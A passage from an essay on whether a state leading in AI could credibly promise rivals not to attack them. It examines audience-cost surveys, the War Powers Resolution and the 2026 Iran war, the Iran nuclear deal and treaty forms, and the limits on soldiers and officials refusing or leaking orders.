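Other experiments suggest that leaders don't need to be widely trusted for an excuse to work. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports a survey conducted between Donald Trump's 2016 election and his inauguration. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down from a threat, which suggests that partisans don't forgive their own leader everything. But Trump could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats, who doubted his credibility, accepted this. *To War or Not to War* reports a December 2021 survey in Japan that presented respondents with a scenario in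 which the country loses a disputed island to China. The Japanese government could reduce the penalty for not fighting in four ways: stressing the danger of war, stressing likely casualties, accepting United Nations mediation, or going to an international court.

These excuses are all for not fighting, and voters may be less willing to accept an excuse for starting a war. In Levy and colleagues' data, new information raised approval by 36 points for the president who backed out but only 10 for the president who backed in. However, the penalty for backing in was smaller, and 10 points was enough to remove it.

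Han and Fu's *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* uses a survey about territorial disputes to study the question in China. It tests two excuses for using force after promising restraint, both drawn from Chinese diplomatic language: that foreign powers have interfered, and that the other side has betrayed China's trust. The 2025 conference abstract gives hypotheses rather than results. The betrayal excuse is still instructive, because a government can use it against almost any rival that has taken precautions. A weaker state that spies on a stronger one, or secretly builds weapons in case the promise fails, gives the stronger state a reason to say that the promise no longer applies.

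Excuses might work less well when the promise is part of a formal agreement. In a 2023 study with Mark Souva and Weifang Xu, Quek found that several ways of explaining away a broken threat did not help a leader who broke a formal alliance. The public was less angry, though, when keeping the commitment would have been very costly. An alliance is a promise to fight, so a treaty promising not to fight may not work the same way. Still, the result gives a rival one reason to prefer a treaty to a speech.

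### From someone else's war to an attack on the promisee

The crisis in these surveys differs considerably from the case that matters to a leading state's rivals. In Tomz's story and Levy and colleagues' version of it, another country starts a war, and the president either stays out or joins. A president who joins after promising to stay out is breaking a promise in order to help a victim of aggression. A leading state that broke a promise of restraint would itself be the aggressor, against the state it had promised not to attack.

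Levy and colleagues caution that the president's promise in their study was meant for the American public at least as much as for the foreign country. It gave the invader nothing in return for behaving well and didn't specify when it would stop applying. They propose testing how voters react to "we will not intervene", to the same words with "at this time" added, and to a promise never to intervene under any circumstances.

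It's not clear whether voters would be harsher or milder if the president attacked the state that had received the promise. They might be harsher because attacking a country that relied on an American promise looks treacherous, while rescuing an invaded one looks generous. When Levy and colleagues asked in a later round of the survey whether the president had handled the situation in the morally right way, respondents again marked down inconsistent presidents, though less for backing in than for backing out. Voters might be milder because the state that received the promise is a rival. They may feel they owe it little, and may have wanted a tougher policy toward it from the start.

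Voters' feelings about the rival probably matter more than the promise. Quek and Mark Bell note that people in liberal democracies are less willing to use force against other democracies, and found that people in China are also less willing to use force against democracies. This reluctance might keep a democratic rival fairly safe, whatever the leader had promised. But a leading democracy would more likely promise restraint to an authoritarian rival, which could not count on this reluctance.

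The surveys also describe a single president who makes a promise and breaks it soon afterward. A successor who broke the promise would not be contradicting herself, and might even have won office by campaigning against it. Voters who punish leaders for contradicting themselves would have no obvious reason to punish her.

Real promises of restraint usually come with conditions, so a leader who makes one can also be penalized for backing out of a threat. Suppose a leader has said that she won't attack a rival unless it crosses some line, and nobody is sure whether it has. If she attacks and voters decide that it hadn't, she has broken her promise, which would lower her approval by 10 points on Levy and colleagues' figures. If she holds back and voters decide that it had, she has failed to carry out a threat, which would lower it by 24. She would protect her approval by attacking whenever she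 thought there was more than a 29 percent chance, or 10/(10 + 24), that voters would say the rival had crossed the line. This is only a rough guide, because it applies numbers from one scenario to another. But if voters do mind an abandoned threat more than a broken promise of restraint, audience costs would push a leader toward force in doubtful cases, and a rival would be right to worry about any promise with a vague condition.

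### Whether leaders really pay

Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found hardly any evidence of them in crises since 1945. They argue that leaders avoid clear threats to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. The public also cares about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat, so a threat adds little. And authoritarian governments that receive threats don't reason about democratic politics as the theory requires.

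The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, because in these cases the democracy's audience costs might have persuaded its opponent to give way. For that to happen, the opponent had to understand that the democracy's leaders would find it politically hard to retreat. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, when Britain confronted Russia, the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had made no precise commitment that anyone could blame him for breaking. He also didn't need one to stand firm, because he had no wish to retreat without satisfactory terms.

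Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs should be hard to find in the historical record. Schultz argued in 2001 that a leader who expects heavy punishment for backing down from a threat will avoid doing so, so historians will rarely see the punishment. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, gives this as a reason to use experiments. The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose ten leaders have promised not to attack. Eight would be punished severely for breaking their promise, so they keep it. The other two have a good excuse, attack, and go unpunished. A historian who looked only at the two broken promises would conclude that voters never punish anyone, although fear of punishment had kept the other eight leaders from attacking.

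However, the record would look the same if the eight leaders had never wanted to attack. Selection also works differently for promises than for threats. Threats are dangerous to make, so leaders have reason to avoid them, but a leader with no present plan to attack can promise peace without giving anything up. There should therefore be many such promises, and voters should see some of them broken.

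*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) tries to get around the selection problem by fitting a mathematical model of crisis escalation to the history of disputes between countries and estimating how large each country's audience costs must have been to produce the recorded behaviour. The results depend on whether the model describes crises correctly. They suggest that a free press and rules for choosing and removing the executive affect the size of audience costs, and that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall by discouraging opponents from starting disputes. But a country with higher audience costs also starts more disputes itself, because it can expect its opponents to back down, which is not reassuring to the weaker side. This finding, too, is about threats rather than promises of restraint.

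Levy and colleagues give two historical cases of backing in, and both fit the sceptics' view fairly well. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then took the country into it. Abraham Lincoln's case is closer to a promise of restraint, because he made his promise to the people he later attacked. In his first inaugural address in March 1861, he told the seceding Southern states that "there will be no invasion". He kept to this even after Southern forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April, and wrote to a Maryland politician that he had no purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". In late June he called two councils of war to authorize an attack there.

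Lincoln had used a vague word and could point to an attack by the other side, so he had what a leader needs to escape punishment for inconsistency. He won re-election in 1864. The Southerners who had received the promise did not vote in that election, just as a foreign rival would have no vote in the leading state.

### When breaking the promise pays

A leading state would be most tempted to break its promise when it expected to win easily and gain a great deal. Levy and colleagues' respondents read nothing about how many soldiers died or whether the intervention succeeded, so the 12-point penalty is for breaking a promise when the result is unknown.

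Most of the indirect evidence suggests that voters would punish a leader less for breaking the promise if the use of force succeeded. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) argues that earlier experiments mixed up several reasons for disapproval, and that most of the penalty was for failing to achieve the outcome people wanted. A president who threatens an invader and then does nothing has been inconsistent, but has also let the invader win. If people object mainly to the invader winning, a president who breaks a promise and gets the country something it wants should face less punishment.

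People might still punish a successful betrayal if they cared about their country's reputation for keeping its word, because a victory doesn't repair that. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post, describes an experiment in which Americans disapproved of leaders who backed down, whether those leaders were American or foreign. Concern for their own country's reputation can't explain why they disapproved of foreign leaders. The post also argues that the usual comparison, between a leader who backs down and one who stays out from the start, is biased toward finding audience costs.

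Theorists have begun to drop the assumption that voters always punish a broken commitment. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, models when citizens will punish a leader for breaking her word and when the prospect of punishment is enough to make her keep it.

The illustrative model held the political penalty for breaking the promise fixed, but if voters share in the gain from attacking, the penalty falls as the gain rises. Suppose the gain doubles from 10 to 20, and voters are pleased enough that the penalty drops from 5 to 1. The leader's total from attacking is then 7.2, compared with 4 if the penalty had stayed at 5. The penalty would therefore be weakest when the leader was most tempted to break the promise.

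Voters who think conquest is wrong, or who don't want to pay for it, would object to the attack even if it succeeded. They would be the more dependable protection for a rival, but they would object just as much if the leader had never promised anything. The rival would then learn little from the promise that it couldn't already learn from the voters' dislike of war. Voters dislike war partly because soldiers die in it, and a government with enough machines might no longer have to risk soldiers' lives.

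## Do legislatures, laws and open government hold leaders to such promises?

Voters can punish a leader only after she has broken a promise, but a legislature is supposed to be consulted beforehand. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. On paper, a president who wanted to attack a state that the United States had promised to leave alone would have to persuade Congress first. But Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have since fought some wars with its authorization and many without it. Their record is the best available test of this check, because the United States is the state most likely to lead in AI.

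### The sixty-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, to regain some control after the Vietnam War. It has four main parts:

- The president must consult Congress, where possible, before sending forces into hostilities.
- The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of doing so.
- The president must stop within 60 days unless Congress has declared war or authorized the fighting. A president who needs more time to withdraw troops safely can take another 30 days.
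- Congress can order an earlier end by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president.

The Supreme Court undermined the last part in 1983, when it ruled in an immigration case that such measures have no legal force unless they go to the president for signature or veto. Congress therefore has to use a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under the 1973 design, 218 members of the House and 51 senators could end a war. If the president objects, it now takes 290 and 67, so 34 senators can keep a war going. Congress passed joint resolutions against American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against hostilities with Iran in 2020. Donald Trump vetoed both, and Congress did not come close to overriding either veto.

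The sixty-day limit in the 1973 War Powers Resolution would be little help to a rival that feared a short, decisive attack. In practice, presidents treat the law as permission to fight for sixty days, although it does not authorize them to do so.

### How presidents have read the law

The War Powers Resolution doesn't define "hostilities", and Barack Obama's lawyers took advantage of this in 2011. American forces began attacking Libya on 19 March, and the campaign was still going on when the law's sixty-day limit ran out on 20 May. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the limit did not apply because the operation did not amount to hostilities. He argued that the mission was limited, American forces were in little danger, the conflict was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using only modest force in support of its allies.

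Many members of Congress rejected this argument, but Congress neither authorized the operation nor stopped it. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing it, then voted down a bill to cut most of its funding. A federal judge later dismissed a lawsuit by ten members because they had no standing to sue. Qaddafi, the campaign's target, had given up his nuclear programme in 2003 after American and British assurances.

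Under a separate legal argument, a president can start an attack without asking Congress. In April 2018 American, British and French forces struck three Syrian sites linked to chemical weapons in a single night. Steven Engel, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the president could order this alone. He argued that the strikes served important national interests and that their expected nature, scope and duration did not "rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense". The executive branch's own lawyers make this judgement before the attack.

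Engel's test gives a strong rival some protection. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could escalate into a catastrophe, so it would be hard to present as less than a war. But the protection would shrink as the leading state pulled ahead, because lawyers would see an attack as limited if the rival could not retaliate. Koh's reasoning would apply even more easily to an attack that put no American soldiers in danger.

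The Trump administration also held that it did not need approval from Congress for its June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, though some members disagreed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, Patell and Guest (2026) note that the legal justification rested partly on the defence of another country, and that a government could use similar logic to justify turning powerful AI against a rival.

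### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran. Trump again did not ask Congress first. He notified it on 2 March, so the sixty days ran out on 1 May. On 30 April Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock. The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. According to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026), the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, an act of war, and had more than 50,000 service members in the region. WTOP News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported that Susan Collins, a Republican senator, called the deadline "not a suggestion", but that Congress made no attempt to enforce it.

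Fighting resumed on 7 July, and Trump sent Congress a new notice. This opened another sixty-day window (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Presidents of both parties had restarted the sixty-day count in earlier on-and-off conflicts (Nation Thailand, *Trump says Iran war has ended as Congress deadline arrives*, 2026). The second window closed in early September, but the war was still going on in early December, and Congress had not authorized it.

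On 23 June, between the two rounds of fighting, the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution, already passed by the House, that directed Trump to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. It was the first time both chambers had passed the kind of resolution that the 1973 law provides for. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who sponsored it, insisted that it was binding, according to East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026). ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House dismissed it as having "no significance". The next day Trump berated Republican senators at a private lunch, and a separate attempt to limit his powers then failed.

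The vote came six days after the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement. Washington lifted its blockade and its sanctions on Iranian oil, and Tehran agreed to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz and let ships through while the two sides negotiated. A vote by Congress against further fighting could have helped convince Iran that the Americans would keep their side of the bargain. But the administration warned that limiting the president could weaken its leverage in the negotiations, according to ETV Bharat's *US Congress Passes Symbolic Iran War Rebuke To Trump* (2026). This is Pauly's assurance dilemma inside one government. The president wanted to keep the threat of more fighting credible, and a legislature that made the promise of restraint more believable was an obstacle to that.

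Trump said he resumed the strikes two weeks later because Iran had broken the agreement by attacking commercial ships. If so, he may not have broken a promise, because the American side of the agreement depended on Iran's conduct. But he did not need anyone outside the executive branch to agree that Iran was in breach, and the legislature that had just voted against the war had no part in deciding whether it was.

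### What voters and the new Congress could do

The war was an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November, which went very badly for Trump's party. About six in ten of more than 100,000 voters surveyed called the military action the wrong decision, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. Voters also named the war's toll on the economy among their main concerns, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. The same article quotes Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who has led many of the attempts to end the war, describing it as a war waged by a president who had said he wouldn't wage one.

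The election is better evidence than a survey experiment that a war can seriously damage a government politically, but it is poor evidence that voters punish broken promises, because nobody can separate the effect of Trump's inconsistency from that of petrol prices. Kaine was also referring to a promise made to Americans, not to Iran. The punishment came eight months after the first strikes, and it fell on other Republicans because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term.

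Later that month the Senate rejected another resolution to end the war, by 48 to 51. A similar measure had failed by 49 to 50 in September. Even a tie would not have been enough then, because Vice President JD Vance could have voted it down (*Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026). He had done this earlier in the year with a resolution on Venezuela. American forces had seized that country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had supported the September measure, voted against the November one and called it "just a statement from Congress".

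Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. These majorities are still too small to end the war by an ordinary law. Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that Democrats will lack the votes to overcome a veto or even a filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block most bills.

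| To pass a law | Senate votes needed | Democrats short by | House votes needed | Democrats short by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the president signs it | 60, to end a filibuster | 4 | 218 | none |
| If the president vetoes it | 67 | 11 | 290 | 32 |

Anderson therefore expects Democrats to wait for bills that Trump needs too badly to veto. Spending bills are the obvious choice because deadlock over them hurts the president too. He can keep fighting if Congress fails to pass a war-powers resolution, but the government runs out of money if Congress fails to pass a budget. Congress used this leverage in 1973. Nixon vetoed a bill that would have ended the bombing of Cambodia at once, but the government needed money for the new fiscal year, and a few days later he accepted a law that ended all American combat in Indochina on 15 August.

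In December 2026 three Democratic senators, Kaine, Tammy Duckworth and Jeff Merkley, were trying to use the 11 December funding deadline to cut off money for the war with Iran. Common Dreams' *Critics Warn Against Democrats Feigning Opposition to Trump's Iran War* (2026) reports that other Democrats hesitated. Senator Mark Kelly wanted to pressure the president but worried about ending the war in a way that left the country worse off, and he repeated that worry when asked how the United States would keep its leverage over Iran. Even legislators who think a war was a mistake may not want to restrict the government while the war is being fought.

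Congress's power of the purse restrains a president most in a long war. One Democratic senator put the cost of the Iran war at $48.3 billion by November, and a war on that scale eventually needs new money. A president who won within a few weeks using weapons Congress had already paid for would not have to ask for more money.

### Secret programmes and covert action

Congress can object only to what it knows about. In 1969 and 1970 Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret for fourteen months, and the Air Force kept false records of the missions. The *New York Times* reported the bombing two months after it began, to little effect, and Congress did not get a full account until 1973. The secret came out, as the theory of open government predicts, but long after the campaign had ended.

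A rival would worry most about programmes for new weapons, and the Department of Defense can make these special access programmes, which have stricter secrecy rules than ordinary classified work. The department normally reports on special access programmes to the defence committees of Congress, but the defence secretary can waive part of this reporting. For a waived programme, only the chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff director and a designated security manager of each relevant committee receive the information. Patell and Guest expect that weapons derived from powerful AI might well end up in such programmes.

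Covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without its role being apparent, has its own reporting rules. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of both chambers before an operation begins. Patell and Guest describe three exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. Washington calls them the Gang of Eight.
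- If the president gives no notice beforehand, she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. Congress and the White House have long disagreed about what "timely" means.
- After 180 days, the president can continue to keep the full committees uninformed by telling the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances still apply.

Patell and Guest conclude that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. In January 1986, before Congress tightened the rules to their present form, Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered that Congress not be told. Members learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

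With this kind of secrecy, a rival learns less from seeing no sign of hostile plans, and a leader has less to fear from voters. Yoder and Spaniel argue that a plan known to very few people is still hard to carry out well. A large war is also impossible to hide once it starts. The rules leave the most room for operations that need few people but have large effects, such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's weapons.

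Opening these programmes to more legislators would not automatically reassure a rival. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a public change in the rules for AI-derived weapons could lead the rival to think such weapons are on the way, and so encourage the preventive attack the change was meant to avert.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The clearest recent case of a rival having to judge an American promise by looking at American politics is the nuclear deal that Iran made in 2015 with the United States and five other powers. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors, and the other countries agreed to lift sanctions in return. The American promise was a conditional assurance, and Pauly argues that a government giving one has to manage spoilers, meaning it must show the target that nobody else will impose the punishment anyway. For Obama the main potential spoiler was Congress,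 which had written many of the sanctions into law.

In March 2015, during the nuclear negotiations, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, that Congress would regard anything less as a mere executive agreement, and that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many of them would stay much longer. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that revoking the deal would violate international law.

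Obama's critics and defenders argued about whether the senators had undermined their own government, but the letter was accurate. A dictator's domestic rivals could not have published it. It is an unusually direct example of Schultz's mechanism, in which the opposition tells foreigners what the government would rather they didn't dwell on.

Congress then passed a law giving itself time to review any agreement. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal went into effect although a majority of the Senate opposed it. Congress also left the sanctions laws in place, and Obama suspended them with waivers that lasted only a few months. Each president therefore had to keep signing new waivers to keep the promise, and could break it by not signing.

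Trump, who had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He argued that the deal was too weak because some of its limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to leave. In October 2017 he had refused to certify that the deal was in the American interest, which allowed Congress to restore the sanctions by a fast procedure, but Congress chose not to. Congress had been able to keep Obama from making a more durable promise, but it could not make Trump keep the weaker one, even though it was reluctant to break that promise itself.

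When the Biden administration tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran's negotiators asked for a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president. American officials replied that no president could give one.

Iran's decision to sign in 2015, despite the letter, shows that a promise doesn't have to be fully credible to be accepted. Pauly describes every concession as a bet that the punishment will not come. Iran got relief from sanctions at once, and it kept the knowledge and most of the equipment it needed to expand enrichment if the bet failed. It began expanding enrichment in 2019.

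### Treaties and executive agreements

The senators implied in their letter that a treaty would have been safer for Iran. American presidents can make a promise in several legal forms, but the rules for entering an agreement vary much more among these forms than the rules for leaving one.

| Form | Who must agree | How presidents have left | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Alone, by giving notice | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
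| Executive agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority of each chamber | Law unsettled | Trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, 2020 |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | President | Alone | Many military and diplomatic arrangements |
| Political commitment | President | Alone, at any time | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

In 2015 the State Department told a member of Congress that the Iran deal rested on political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, though opponents called it the latter. A political commitment was the weakest form available in American law.

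A treaty might not have saved it. Jimmy Carter ended the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and when senators sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

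A treaty would have shown Iran how many Americans supported the promise. Obama's party held 46 Senate seats in 2015, counting two independents, so a treaty would have needed at least 21 Republican votes. A Republican candidate in 2016 would have had much less reason to attack a deal with that much Republican support. The effort that Martin stresses shows only what the current president wants, but votes from the other party are also some evidence of what the next president will want.

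The Senate's two-thirds requirement also makes such treaties rare. A president who can't find 67 votes for a modest limit that benefits a rival is unlikely to find them for a pledge never to use the country's greatest military advantage. The leading state may therefore be unable to offer its rivals the kind of promise they would trust most.

The United States has made a general promise of restraint by treaty in the United Nations Charter, which the Senate approved in 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. American forces have since attacked several countries without that approval, including Yugoslavia in 1999 and Syria in 2018. Because of the Charter, administrations usually defend such attacks with a legal argument, but its exceptions are broad enough to provide one.

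Treaties often give a rival time to prepare before a state withdraws. Bush had to give six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If a pledge not to attack had a similar clause, and the leading state respected it, a rival would have warning that the leading state was reconsidering. Six months could be enough to disperse weapons or find allies. The notice would be much less useful to a rival already too far behind for either step to help.

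### When a legislature does stop an attack

Legislatures have occasionally prevented an attack. In August 2013 the British government wanted to join American strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, and the prime minister, David Cameron, gave up the idea. Obama then decided to ask Congress, although he maintained that he didn't have to. With the votes looking doubtful, he postponed the request and accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons.

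Cameron and Obama both chose to ask their legislatures first. No statute required Cameron to hold the vote, and Obama could have acted without Congress's approval, as Trump did in 2018. A leader who means to break a promise of restraint has good reason not to ask, because a debate would warn the rival and a refusal would make going ahead harder.

The war of 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly American institutions respond to an attack that nobody has put to a vote. Both chambers first voted against the war 115 days after it started. Congressional elections came after 248 days, and the new Congress takes office after more than 300. The sixty-day limit may have had some influence before that. Trump wrote a letter on the deadline claiming that the war was over, which he need not have done if the law meant nothing to him, and presidents who expect trouble after sixty days have a reason to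 keep operations short. But a rule that favours short operations does little to reassure a state that fears it could lose everything in a short operation.

The illustrative model gave the leader a 50 percent chance that someone would block her order, without separating the legislature and courts from soldiers and officials. Suppose the legislature and courts account for 20 of those 50 points. If the attack is too quick or too secret for them to act, the chance of a block falls to 30 percent, her total rises from −1 to 1, and she breaks the promise. A larger political penalty could still deter her, but it would have to rise from 5 to more than 6.25. The 2026 election suggests that a long, expensive war can hurt a leader's party that much. A short, successful one might not hurt the party at all. Until Congress finds out and votes, only the people the president orders to plan the war and carry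 it out can stop it.

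## Can soldiers and officials stop a government from breaking its word?

The people who plan and carry out a war can refuse an order, delay it, leak it, resign over it, or publicly call it a mistake. American law leaves officers less room to do these things than their oath to the Constitution might suggest.

### What an officer may refuse

American military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order, and in wartime the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. Courts presume that orders are lawful, so a soldier refuses one at her own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a plainly criminal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier must refuse such an order, and a court can convict her for obeying it if any ordinary person would have known it was unlawful. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder over the killing of villagers at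 My Lai in 1968, although he said he was following orders.

The duty to disobey unlawful orders covers crimes committed in fighting a war, but not the decision to go to war, which is the decision that breaks a promise of restraint. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada tried to resign and, when the Army wouldn't let him, refused to go to Iraq. He argued that the war violated the United Nations Charter, a treaty the United States had ratified. The military judge barred the argument, holding that the legality of a war was not a question for his court. The trial later ended on a procedural point, and the Army discharged Watada in 2009. A general who refused to attack a state that the United States had promised by treaty to leave alone might win sympathy in Congress and the press, but a court probably wouldn't accept the treaty as a defence.

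Where the law does limit an order, soldiers often can't find out in time whether it is legal. In June 2025 Trump took control of 4,000 members of California's National Guard and sent them to protests in Los Angeles. A judge ordered him to return them to the state, but an appeals court let him keep them while the case went on. The appeals court ruled on 23 October 2026 that he had exceeded his authority, according to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). A guardsman who had refused to go would have waited sixteen months for that ruling.

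Clear rules don't guarantee refusal either. The Pentagon's law of war manual cites an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of one that is clearly illegal. On 2 September 2025 American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that officials said was carrying drugs, then struck again and killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The administration maintained that the second strike was lawful.

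### Delay, resignation and leaks

Officials who won't openly refuse an order can sometimes delay it until the leader changes her mind. When Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners in September 1970, Nixon ordered air strikes on their bases. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, later said he had blamed bad weather for the delay until Nixon dropped the idea. Stalling can work against an impulsive order, but it is much less useful against an attack that a leader has wanted for months.

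Resignations have done little to stop democracies from going to war. In 1956 Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, secretly agreed with France and Israel that Israel would attack Egypt so that British and French troops could intervene as supposed peacemakers. Eden kept the plan from the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser. The head of the navy, Lord Mountbatten, objected and asked to step down, but obeyed a written order to stay at his post. A junior minister, Anthony Nutting, resigned after the attack had started. American financial pressure, which Eden had not foreseen, soon ended the attack but came too late to prevent it. Eden's secrecy had shut out people who might have warned him, as Yoder and Spaniel's argument would predict.

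Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the head of Britain's armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, insisted on a clear assurance that the war was legal. The attorney general, who had earlier expressed doubts, gave him one. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior Foreign Office lawyer, resigned because she thought the war was unlawful. Katharine Gun, a translator in British intelligence, leaked an American request for help in spying on members of the Security Council, but the invasion went ahead on schedule.

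A leak could help a rival more if it arrived before the attack, but only if the rival believed it. In 1939 Germany assured the Netherlands that it would respect Dutch neutrality. Hans Oster, a colonel in German military intelligence, repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when the invasion would come, but Hitler kept postponing it, so Dutch commanders grew sceptical of the warnings. On 9 May 1940 Oster correctly warned that the attack would begin the next morning. The Netherlands surrendered within a week.

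Soldiers are more likely to refuse orders to fire on their own people than orders to fight foreigners, though many still obey. Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building during the coup of August 1991, and the coup failed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters and went to prison, but other commanders carried out the order. In wars against foreigners, mass refusals have tended to follow long and costly failure. French soldiers mutinied in 1917 after a disastrous offensive, but most were still willing to hold their trenches. A rival that feared a short attack by a confident army could therefore expect little protection from soldiers refusing to fight.

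### General Milley's calls to Beijing

In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, spoke by secure video to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. He promised restraint. PBS reported that Milley later described his message to a Senate committee as "We are not going to attack you."

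Milley explained how the calls came about in a memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. From August 2020, Chinese scholars, officers and state media speculated that the Trump administration might provoke a crisis to help it win the November election. On 21 October, foreign media claimed that all five of China's regional commands were on high alert. The next day, Defence Secretary Mark Esper directed Milley to contact Li. Before Milley and Li spoke, a Chinese military spokesman said publicly that Esper had assured China that the United States was not planning a crisis.

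Milley's staff asked for a second call in November, and on 31 December the Chinese military proposed two possible dates. Two days before Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, the two sides agreed to hold the call on 8 January. The riot therefore can't explain why the call took place, although it may have affected what the generals said.

The public learned of the calls in September 2021 from *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) reported that the book described the calls as secret and claimed Milley had promised to warn China first if he was ordered to attack. The Washington Times (2021) reported that some Republicans wanted him to resign for trying to get around civilian leaders. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) wrote to the defence secretary that the calls raised doubts about Milley's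 respect for the chain of command.

Good Morning America (2021) reported Milley's testimony that he had coordinated both calls with the staffs of Esper and Christopher Miller, who replaced Esper in November. Milley said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China, and that it was his job to convey that. He acknowledged telling Li that he would call if an attack were coming, but said he meant to calm Li down. He told a House committee, "I'm not going to tip off any enemy" about an actual plan (Task & Purpose, 2021).

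If Milley's account is right, he passed on the president's intentions and did not restrain him. Li may still have learned something, because an officer who expects to deal with the same counterpart again has a reputation to protect. If the book is right, Milley gave Li something more valuable by promising to expose an attack. But that promise would have been insubordinate, and Li could not have known whether Milley would keep it.

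Milley also had limited power to help. By law the chairman advises the president and does not command troops. Orders to the commanders normally pass through him, but the president can direct otherwise. A president who suspected that the chairman would warn the enemy could leave him out.

It is hard to tell whether the calls reassured China. China was willing to arrange another, which suggests that it found the first useful or that it was still worried. Milley's timeline ends on 30 January with reports that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness, but by then Trump had been out of office for ten days. Esper, who had ordered the first call, lost his job ten days after it.

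### Advice that moves opinion

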